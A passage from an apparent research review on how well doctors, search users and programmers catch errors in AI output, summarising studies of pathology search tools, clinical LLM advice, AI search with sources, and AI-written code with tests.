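All these differences were statistically significant. The pathologists trusted SMILY more, but the choice of interface had no significant effect on the accuracy of their diagnoses (p = 0.55) or on their confidence in them (p = 0.7). This is some evidence against the idea that control inflates confidence, although the pathologists could have been more confident in their wrong diagnoses without the overall result showing it.

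The study produced only 36 diagnoses with each interface, too few to detect subtle changes in accuracy, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. If pathologists were right about 70% of the time with the ranked list and the diagnoses were independent, a study of this size would more likely than not miss an improvement of 15 percentage points. SMILY also let users group the results by diagnosis and look at more variants of each, so even a clear difference in accuracy might not have come from the three refinement tools.

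The researchers didn't ask the pathologists to accept or reject individual search results, so the study also doesn't measure how often they caught irrelevant images. Diagnostic accuracy can't stand in for that measure, because a pathologist could spot every irrelevant image and still misjudge the cancer, or be misled by several and reach the right diagnosis from experience.

### Telling the algorithm's errors from one's own

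The pathologists' comments as they worked suggest that the controls might help doctors check surprising results. Such results made the pathologists wonder whether the algorithm was wrong or had detected something they had missed. One saw image after image of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, a growth of abnormal cells in the prostate's glands, and said, "Now I'm questioning myself." To find out, pathologists removed whatever they suspected was misleading the algorithm, usually by cropping it out, and searched again. Some later cropped out such areas before searching.

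If the puzzling images disappear after a crop, the pathologist learns which part of the tissue brought them up, but not whether the AI or the pathologist was wrong. The area cropped out might be an irrelevant smudge, or it might be abnormal tissue that the pathologist had overlooked. The pathologist still has to look at the original image again to decide, and the test helps mainly by showing where to look.

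The pathologists also used refinement to judge how likely a diagnosis was. Some felt reassured when each round returned more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. Cai and colleagues warn that this could lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. They found no sign that SMILY had made decisions worse, but the way the tools work shows how it could. Suppose a pathologist is torn between Gleason grades 3 and 4, two neighbouring levels of severity in prostate cancer, and pins a few grade 3 images. SMILY then searches for similar images, so it will probably return more of grade 3 whichever grade the patient has. If the page would fill with grade 3 images 90% of the time when the patient has grade 3 and 75% when the patient has grade 4, a page full of them should raise the probability of grade 3 from 50% to only about 55%.

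The sliders carry a similar risk, because the extent of gland fusion helps distinguish the two grades. A pathologist who asks for more fusion is also, in effect, asking for more grade 4 images. One participant worried about "injecting too much of my interpretation into it." Cai and colleagues suggest that a tool could point out refinements the user hasn't tried, or highlight a refinement that has strengthened the case for a different diagnosis.

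### Improving the model instead of checking it

SMILY's controls change one search at a time. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) studies controls that let people change the model itself by changing its training data. The 74 participants were doctors, nurses, paramedics and other healthcare workers, some still in training. Their task was to improve a model that predicts type 2 diabetes from measurements such as blood glucose, body mass index and age. The training data had known problems, including many zeros in place of real measurements and far more people without diabetes than with it.

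Half the participants steered the model by hand, choosing which measurements it should use and setting upper and lower limits for each. The others reviewed problems the system had found and chose which automatic corrections to apply. Everyone had ten minutes and could retrain the model as often as they liked. In the manual group, 84% ended with a more accurate model than they started with, compared with 67% in the automated group. Trust did not change significantly in either group.

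Better model performance doesn't show that participants noticed errors, because they didn't have to judge whether particular predictions were right. They could also raise the model's accuracy by trial and error, keeping whichever settings worked, without knowing what had been wrong with the data. Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested how well people understood what drove the model's predictions. Scores rose significantly in the manual group, but the improvement did not differ significantly between the groups. Whether that understanding would help anyone catch a wrong prediction remains untested.

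### How often doctors resist wrong advice

Doctors can be poor at rejecting wrong AI advice when they have no steering controls. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. They may have rejected wrong suggestions somewhat more often than these figures show, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose another wrong rating.

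Other trials report much lower rates of harm, but these can be misleading. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 observations counted as harmful adoption of an AI error. That count includes only cases in which accuracy fell after the pathologist received AI help. Like the RSR, it leaves out cases in which the pathologist would have made the AI's mistake unaided, so we can't conclude that the pathologists caught the other 108 errors.

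Another problem is that language models can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

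Physicians who received error-free recommendations got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the group whose recommendations included errors. That group saw wrong advice in three cases and unaltered advice in three others. If they did as well as the other physicians on the unaltered cases, they were right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Some physicians never consulted the recommendations, so the 62% doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors. The trial compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show whether questioning the AI would have helped physicians avoid the errors.

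*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured resistance to wrong advice more directly. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature and cites its sources. As an inspection control, the physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and they could then change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians' RSR averaged 64.6% across two very different situations.

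| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| Switched to CORA's answer when it was right (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |

Relying on sources was reasonable. On the questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings determined which answers counted as supported. A physician already persuaded by CORA's answer might have read its sources more generously, so the persuasion may partly explain the apparent support.

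### Talking back to the AI

In other trials, doctors could challenge a doubtful claim in conversation with the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 clinicians. Some saw the AI's analysis before forming their own. The others diagnosed each case first, then pasted in their answers and received the AI's analysis as a second opinion. In both groups, the AI could compare its conclusions with the clinician's and criticise each diagnosis, and the clinician could then question it freely.

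Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. Almost all (96% and 97%) agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses. But among those who used it as a second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases and rose in 36%. Clinicians answered the question about confidence only once, at the end, so we can't tell whether they also felt more confident in the cases where their scores fell.

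The conversation may have contributed little to the improvement. A third of the clinicians in the second-opinion group wrote only the required case and answers, yet all of them changed at least some of their answers after reading the AI's analysis. The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had answered first. Everett and colleagues concluded that the AI was anchoring on the clinician's answers, despite their instructions to disregard them. A doctor would therefore be wrong to take such agreement as confirmation, since the doctor's own answers may have produced it.

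Challenging an AI can get it to correct a mistake, but in one example from this trial, the clinician had already noticed the mistake before objecting. The AI said a patient had a fever, although the temperature in the case was only 99.6 °F. The clinician caught the error by comparing the AI's statement with the case, then objected, and the AI withdrew the claim.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exchange in a study of nine general cardiologists, who assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist worked alone and another used AMIE, a medical language model from Google. Those with AMIE could read its assessment and chat with it. Heart specialists, who did not know which assessments had involved AI, found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments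 and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. In one case, AMIE invented an abnormality in the heart muscle, but when questioned directly, it acknowledged that the imaging report contained no such finding. It is unclear whether the cardiologist already knew this or learned it by asking.

The cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. They also said AMIE had increased their confidence in 52.3% of cases and reduced it in 14.9%. The 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so it would be the same whether they caught all of them or only half.

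*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. Physicians wrote better plans with access to GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources alone. Those who used it averaged 1.8 exchanges per case, and the number of messages did not predict how well they did. However, the physicians chose how much to chat and may have asked more about harder cases, which could hide a benefit from longer conversations. They also left many of the AI's appropriate recommendations out of their plans, so an interface that made them more suspicious might have prevented errors but also led them to reject more good advice.

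Wu and colleagues also tested AI systems without doctors and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the systems' severe errors. An omission is harder to challenge than an invented fever, because a doctor can ask the AI about a claim that looks odd but has to think of a missing test before asking about it. A broad follow-up such as "what else should I consider?" might help, but none of these trials randomly assigned some doctors to ask questions and others only to read the same advice, so we can't determine from them how much asking questions helped doctors detect errors.

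### Editing what the AI has drafted

Editing a draft requires a doctor to commit to a final version and leaves a record of every change. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of oversight at Google. A version of AMIE interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, with instructions not to give them a diagnosis or medical advice. It then drafted a message to the patient and a medical note that included possible diagnoses and a plan. An experienced primary care doctor reviewed both drafts next to the full transcript and could edit them before approving the message or requesting another consultation. For comparison, the same doctors reviewed drafts by less experienced doctors and by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, without knowing who or what had written each one.

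The reviewing doctors accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent doctors then rated the diagnoses before and after editing. Edits to the AI's drafts improved the diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Edits improved the diagnoses in 20% of scenarios when less experienced doctors had written the drafts, and in 16.7% when nurse practitioners and physician assistants had.

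The AI's drafts left less to fix. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 91.7% of scenarios. That may explain why few edits improved the drafts, but not why more edits made them worse. Many were attempts to shorten the AI's long notes, for instance by deleting its reasons for the diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that the reviewers and the raters may have had different ideas of what a good note is for, since some reviewers were editing with billing or the patient in mind, which could mean that some of the apparent harm was a difference in preference. The reviewers thought that about 40% of the sections they read, across all the drafts, needed a clinically significant edit.

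They seem to have done better with statements that conflicted with the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues found that the AI's notes contained invented or mistaken details about as often as the human ones, and that reviewers consistently corrected them. This is encouraging, but the review was qualitative and didn't measure how many deliberately planted errors the doctors caught. All the reviewers could also edit, so the corrections might have come from reading the draft beside the transcript rather than from editing. Comparing them with reviewers who could only approve or reject the same drafts would separate the two effects.

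Studies of clinical notes suggest that human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that listen to consultations and draft the notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often looks wrong on the page, and a reviewer who knows what was said can correct it. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot in AI-drafted notes, because there is no incorrect text to notice.

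Evidence from everyday practice is more limited. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI note-taker for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them for errors. As with the cardiologists, this method counts only the errors that physicians noticed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* points out that little research has compared real AI drafts with the notes that clinicians sign. Such comparisons can show what doctors changed, but finding the errors they missed would also require checking the signed notes against what happened in the consultation.

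## Do follow-up questions and sources help people catch wrong answers in AI search?

The clinician who caught the AI's invented fever checked it against the temperature recorded in the patient's case. People using AI search, where a chatbot or search engine answers a question in prose instead of only listing web pages, usually have no such record in front of them. They can look for one or ask the AI follow-up questions.

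### Which checks bring in outside evidence?

If the woman planning her trip doubts the assistant's claim that the castle in Lisbon opens on Mondays, she has several options.

| What she does | What she gets | What still depends on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the question or asks a follow-up | A new reply, perhaps based on new web pages | Which pages it reads and how it summarises them |
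| Narrows the results, for instance to official sites | A reply based on better pages | How it summarises them |
| Opens a source that the assistant cited | The page itself | The choice of page |
| Runs an ordinary web search | Pages ranked by a search engine | Nothing, unless she copies the assistant's wording |
| Asks a different AI | Another model's answer | Nothing, though both may have read the same bad page |

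When a user rewords the question, asks a follow-up or narrows the results, the same model still interprets the evidence. If it confused summer opening hours with winter ones, it may do so again. If the user opens the source, they can read the hours themselves.

Even then, several sources may not confirm an answer independently. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited four AI search engines to see whether the pages they cite are AI-generated. Across 712 queries on politics, health and the environment, replies with in-text citations averaged nine citations each. The citations were concentrated on some sites, with a Gini index of 0.68 (0 would mean an even spread and 1 a single site).

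### Asking the AI to say more

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first response was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those cases. Their confidence in those 9 answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 average when they agreed with correct responses.

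The participants then answered the same questions again, this time using follow-up prompts. The researchers suggested some, including "Explain step by step" and "I think you are wrong. Try again". In 44 of 47 cases, people kept their original answer. In the other three, they replaced a wrong answer with a right one. At least 11 of the original answers were wrong, so people left most of their mistakes uncorrected.

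People's confidence changed much more often than their answers, rising in 19 cases and falling in 8. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, which is weak evidence if it also tends to repeat its mistakes. The study was small and had no comparison group that just tried the questions again, so the prompts might not have caused even the three corrections.

Sources seemed to help more than follow-up questions. Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until they found the error through a source.

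### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, and saw a response from a fictitious AI called Theta before answering each one. Theta was wrong half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither, and every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The explanations gave the kind of supporting details that chatbots usually give.

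Each question had only two answers, so disagreeing with Theta meant rejecting its output. The catch rates and false alarm rates below follow directly from the reported results, and the d′ values are calculated from those pooled rates.

| Response included | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Wanted to ask a follow-up when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
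| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 4.92 | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 5.47 | 27.6% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 5.43 | 47.1% |
| Both | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 5.61 | 25.6% |

A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The low catch rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday searches, and the differences between the rows are more informative.

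Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong, and the small change in d′ is well within chance. With sources, people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Their d′ was about 0.5 higher than with the answer alone, roughly three times the standard error if we treat every decision as independent. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain in catching wrong answers, but it also led people to reject fewer right ones.

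Sources therefore improved discrimination, but they raised confidence both when Theta was right (by nearly a full point) and when it was wrong (by about half a point). The average for wrong answers includes people who caught the error, so it doesn't exactly measure how confident people were when they were wrong themselves. But 68% of people who had sources alone accepted the wrong answer, so much of the added confidence in wrong answers was probably misplaced.

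Either feature also made people less interested in steering Theta with follow-up questions. Participants could write a question, but the experiment never showed a reply. When Theta was wrong, 65% wanted to ask something if it gave only its answer, compared with 28% if it also gave an explanation.

People caught 30.3% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. For example, one of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The contradictions arose naturally and in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the difference.

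### Most people don't open the links

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and only 45 did so every time they could. Participants who opened a source did better.

| | Opened a source | Had sources but opened none |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 37.0% | 24.2% |
| False alarm rate | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| d′ | 0.57 | −0.03 |

Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have clicked more. Although the sources were mostly accurate and relevant, people who opened one accepted 63% of wrong answers. They may have skimmed the page or opened a source that didn't settle the question.

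Links can also reassure people who never open them. Some participants said that Theta's answers seemed more credible when they came with sources, and 29 said they had rejected an answer because it had none. Rejecting answers that lack sources would not catch mistakes in a tool that attaches links to every answer.

Researchers often don't check sources either, even though they have professional reasons to. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a survey in which 13 of 75 admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references. These are self-reports, so the true figures could be higher.

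Checking claims takes time, about four minutes each in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026). In that study, 22 people used a set of fact-checking tools on articles containing data and reached 133 verdicts in sessions averaging 24 minutes per person. At that pace, checking nine claims in an AI's reply would take over half an hour. The participants judged 71% of the claims verified and gave the tools average helpfulness ratings between 5.1 and 5.6 out of 7, but neither result measures how many wrong claims they caught.

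### When the AI gets a measurement wrong

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues compared AI search with ordinary search in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). They released an earlier version in 2023 as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. Ninety people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without citing sources.

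On four easy comparisons, people using ordinary search and people using AI were about equally accurate (92% and 95%), and the AI users took about half as long. The fifth comparison involved a 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. On that task, 93% of people using ordinary search chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using AI.

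The query records show how the 51 AI users reached their decisions.

| Queries on the fifth task | People | Got right information and chose correctly | Got wrong information and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Two | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 | 0 |

All 27 people who received wrong information acted on it, so none caught the mistake. None of them refined the query or asked again about a particular car or measurement after seeing the wrong response. The 47% who chose correctly had received the right information from the AI, so they had no mistake to catch. Many of them had reworded the question or broken it into smaller ones before they saw any answer, which happened to avoid the error.

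Asking more questions could have helped. All 11 people who made four or more queries, enough to look up each car's length and cargo space separately, got accurate responses. But the tool always gave the same response to the same wording, so repeating a query word for word would not have helped. The AI users also rated their results as just as reliable as the other group rated theirs, which suggests they were unaware that anything was wrong.

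In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use an AI search tool, this time built on GPT-3. To warn people about possible errors, the tool highlighted measurements in colour for two of the three groups. Both groups saw a number in red if the model had assigned it a probability of 50% or less when generating it. One of these groups also saw more probable numbers in green.

On the difficult task, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting alone and 58% with both colours. The improvement came largely from follow-up queries. Among people who began by asking the AI for a full comparison, those with highlighting followed up in 15 of 31 cases on the difficult task, compared with 5 of 24 on a task where the AI was usually right. Without highlighting, only 2 of 19 made a meaningful follow-up on the difficult task, although the AI's answer had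 led all 19 to the wrong car.

The study's design made follow-up queries unusually effective. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first on the difficult task, so a second query would normally return the right answer. They had also chosen an error that the model generated with low confidence. If a model generated a false number with high confidence, the same system would leave it unmarked or colour it green, and a follow-up might only repeat it.

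### Running one's own search

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who does the searching. They asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine AI answers to general questions, of which three were accurate, three subtly wrong and three plainly wrong. For example, one subtly wrong answer was that swallowed gum often blocks the intestines, and a plainly wrong one was that it causes uncontrollable laughter. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three fixed Google results for each question, and a third searched Google themselves.

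| Average rating (1–5) | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of subtly wrong answers | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of plainly wrong answers | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence about accurate answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence about subtly wrong answers | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence about plainly wrong answers | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

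Search results helped people tell accurate answers from wrong ones, whether they were given fixed results or searched for themselves. The gap between their ratings of accurate and subtly wrong answers was 0.32 points without results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with their own search. People who searched for themselves had the largest gap because they rated accurate answers higher, but they rated wrong answers no lower than people given fixed results did.

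They were also more confident overall. The increase was clearest for accurate answers and was not statistically reliable for subtly wrong ones. Even after searching, people were inclined to believe the subtly wrong answers, rating them above the midpoint of the scale. The study recorded ratings rather than accept-or-reject verdicts, so it doesn't give a catch rate, and the averages don't show how confident people were in their mistaken ratings.

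The searchers in this study started with good queries because the search box already contained the original question, which they could edit. About 91% of the results they found included a correct answer. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) examined a harder case, in which people used ordinary search to check recent news articles. In five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe articles that professional fact-checkers had judged false or misleading.

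In the first experiment, encouraging people to search raised the share who believed false articles by 5.7 percentage points and the share who believed true ones by 7.2 points. In the fifth, the increases were 10.7 and 15 points. People seem to have become more willing to believe articles rather than better at telling true ones from false ones. In another experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had first called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it switched the other way.

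The words people searched for help explain this. When they pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One false story claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did. Someone who checks an AI's claim by pasting it into a search engine could also be shown unreliable sites if the AI took the claim from an unreliable page.

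Searching can also help. In the experiments in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, online search reduced a false belief on average, with the largest reduction among people who were predisposed to believe it and had been told to search with a particular conclusion in mind. The effect probably depends on what information is available, since accurate opening hours for a castle are easier to find than a correction to a false story published yesterday.

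### How the question shapes the answer

People can also bias a search without meaning to. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, then write a search query about it. People tended to write queries about benefits if they believed it was healthy and about risks if they believed it was unhealthy (r = 0.34). Only 8% said they were trying to confirm what they believed.

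The direction of a query affects what people conclude. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The replies acknowledged the other side, but the two groups' opinions still ended up about half a standard deviation apart. The results were similar for future petrol prices and crime rates.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether people notice that their search results are one-sided and correct for it by searching again. In their experiment, 130 people used Google to research the health effects of caffeine. The correlation between beliefs before and after searching was 0.58 among people who searched once and 0.73 among those who searched twice. That difference could be chance (p = 0.08), so the experiment doesn't show that the second search entrenched people's beliefs, but there is also no sign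 that it loosened them.

Changing the search query worked better than adding a second one. When everyone had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", their earlier beliefs had less influence on their final ones. Asking people beforehand to imagine what the opposite search would return also roughly halved the effect of a one-sided query. In another experiment, a chatbot told to present several perspectives shifted people's opinions compared with one told to give the most relevant answer, and people found both equally useful.

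Most of these questions have no single right answer, so the experiments measure how much people's beliefs change, not whether they catch errors. Broader queries also help with only some kinds of doubt. In Leung and Urminsky's example, someone looking up the Eiffel Tower's opening hours gains nothing from also learning its height.

### Errors that users introduce

A user's wording can also cause a capable model to fail. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning by talking to a chatbot. GPT-4o had answered some of the questions correctly in all 50 attempts when it received the full text, yet more than 300 conversations about those questions ended with the user choosing a wrong answer.

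GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one. In 69% of them, the user's first real prompt was not a close copy of the question. People often asked something related but different, for example by leaving out a number needed to solve a maths problem. (Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these shares are approximate.)

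These conversations make re-queries harder to use as a test. If the answer changes after the user rewords the question, the model may have corrected itself, yielded to the user, or answered a different question. In 36% of the conversations, GPT-4o gave the correct answer and the user chose another.

Conversation can also remove errors. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which users ended up with the right answer to questions that GPT-4o alone got right less than 10% of the time. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 49% of those conversations. In about 10% of such conversations across the two models tested, the AI's answer improved as the exchange went on. On balance, talking to the AI helped. When people answered alone first, the conversation corrected 54% of their wrong answers and made 10% of their right answers wrong.

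### When people can check however they like

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested people in conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three of which were wrong, and let them consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the sites they visited. People still accepted wrong answers, and some also rejected right ones.

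Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some people always checked and others never did, so checking wasn't focused on the answers most likely to be wrong. It was more focused when Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted doubtful numbers. People also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its manner was warm than when it was neutral.

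People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who used web search did not. That fits the evidence that different models often make different mistakes. But participants chose how to check, so those who asked a second AI may have differed in other ways. All participants also earned £0.10 per question whether or not they got it right, so they had little reason to check.

An AI asked to check its own work can sometimes find errors if it has the source. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers gave six AI systems papers related to a research question and examined 38 claims by the systems that a paper closely matched the question. Independent checks found 26 of the claims wrong. When the systems checked the claims themselves, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones and kept 9 of the 12 right ones. A user who requested such a check would have far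 fewer wrong claims left to find, but only 64% of the remaining claims would be right, up from 32% before the check.

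## Do tests, edits and re-prompts help programmers find bugs in AI-written code?

Programmers can run AI-written code and see what it does. The result depends on the code and the computer, so it gives them evidence that doesn't come from the model's description of the code. In contrast, a traveller who asks an assistant again about a castle's opening hours gets only more text from the same model.

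That evidence is not enough on its own, because someone still has to know what the program should do. A test combines the evidence with that knowledge by pairing an input with the output a correct program would give. Running a test is inspection because it leaves the code unchanged, while asking the AI to rewrite the code is steering. Some of the tools below combine inspection and steering.

### One wrong function, then another

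Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a function that accepts a string only if it consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by a single underscore. The AI writes version 1. The programmer asks it to check its work, and it replies with version 2. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) uses this task, but both versions here are hypothetical.

```python
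def version_1(text):
    return bool(re.search(r"[a-z]+_[a-z]+$", text))

def version_2(text):
    return bool(re.search(r"^[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+$", text))
```

| Input | What should happen | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aa_bb` | Accept | Accepts | Accepts |
| `aa bb` | Reject | Rejects | Rejects |
| `Hello_world` | Reject | Accepts | Rejects |
| `aa_bb_cc` | Reject | Accepts | Accepts |

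Version 1 ignores the capital H in `Hello_world`. The re-prompt fixed that, which gives the programmer some reason to feel reassured, but version 2 is also wrong. Trying `aa_bb_cc` takes a few seconds and exposes the fault in both versions, even to someone who can't read the patterns. Thinking of that input is harder, and a programmer who tried only `aa_bb` would see both versions pass.

### Does reworking the prompt help?

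Something similar happened in an early experiment on AI-written code, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In it, 47 people, mostly students, were given five short programming tasks in which security mattered. Thirty-three of them could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. In one task, the program had to open files only if they were in a folder called `/safedir`. One participant got code that opened any file, told the AI to exclude files outside the folder, and accepted the new version, which checked that the file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../passwords.txt` passes that check but leads to a file outside the folder, because the two dots mean "go up a level".

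On this task, 12% of people with the assistant wrote a secure program, compared with 29% of those without it. On a database task, 36% of the programs written with the assistant would have let an attacker enter commands disguised as data, compared with 7% of those written without it. People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, and results on the fifth, in C, were mixed. After adjusting for experience, the difference across all the tasks was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

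People with the assistant also rated their programs as more secure, on average, in every task. Perry and colleagues report separate ratings for people whose encryption programs were insecure, which is close to a measure of confidence when wrong. Those people rated their programs' security at 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

Other early evidence was less worrying. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which people writing C with an assistant introduced only 10% more security bugs than people without one. All of these early studies used models that are now very old, so their error rates don't describe current models.

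Perry and colleagues also found that people who put more work into their prompts tended to write safer code. Users could, for example, change the "temperature", a setting that controls how varied the model's replies are. On the encryption task, 20% of those who changed it wrote insecure programs, compared with 70% of those who didn't.

This doesn't show that re-prompting helps, because participants chose how much to rework their prompts and whether to change the temperature, which about half never did. Perry and colleagues point out that people who are comfortable with programming tools may be more likely both to experiment with the settings and to write secure code. The re-prompt could also be a result of catching the mistake, since someone who already suspects a problem has a reason to ask for a safer version.

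Many participants pasted the AI's last output into their next prompt, sometimes several times in a row. Such prompts were common among those whose output people used, but much less common among those that led to secure answers. To measure the effect of re-prompting itself, researchers would have to randomly assign some programmers to do it, then compare how well everyone judged the same first output.

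Running the code didn't always help these participants either. One tested a program for signing messages and submitted it after it passed. The program was insecure, but the tests checked only whether it worked.

### Approving or rejecting a test

Fakhoury and colleagues built a tool, TiCoder, that suggests inputs to try. It uses a language model to generate several programs and several tests, runs every program on every test, and shows the user one test at a time. For the underscore task, the user might have to decide whether the function should accept `aa_bb_cc`. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that accepts it. The user steers the tool by judging what should happen in one case instead of by reading code.

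TiCoder chooses the test that divides the remaining programs most evenly:

score = programs in the smaller group ÷ programs in the larger group

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. If 100 programs split 50–50, the score is 1, and either answer from the user removes half of them. If they split 90–10, the score is 0.11.

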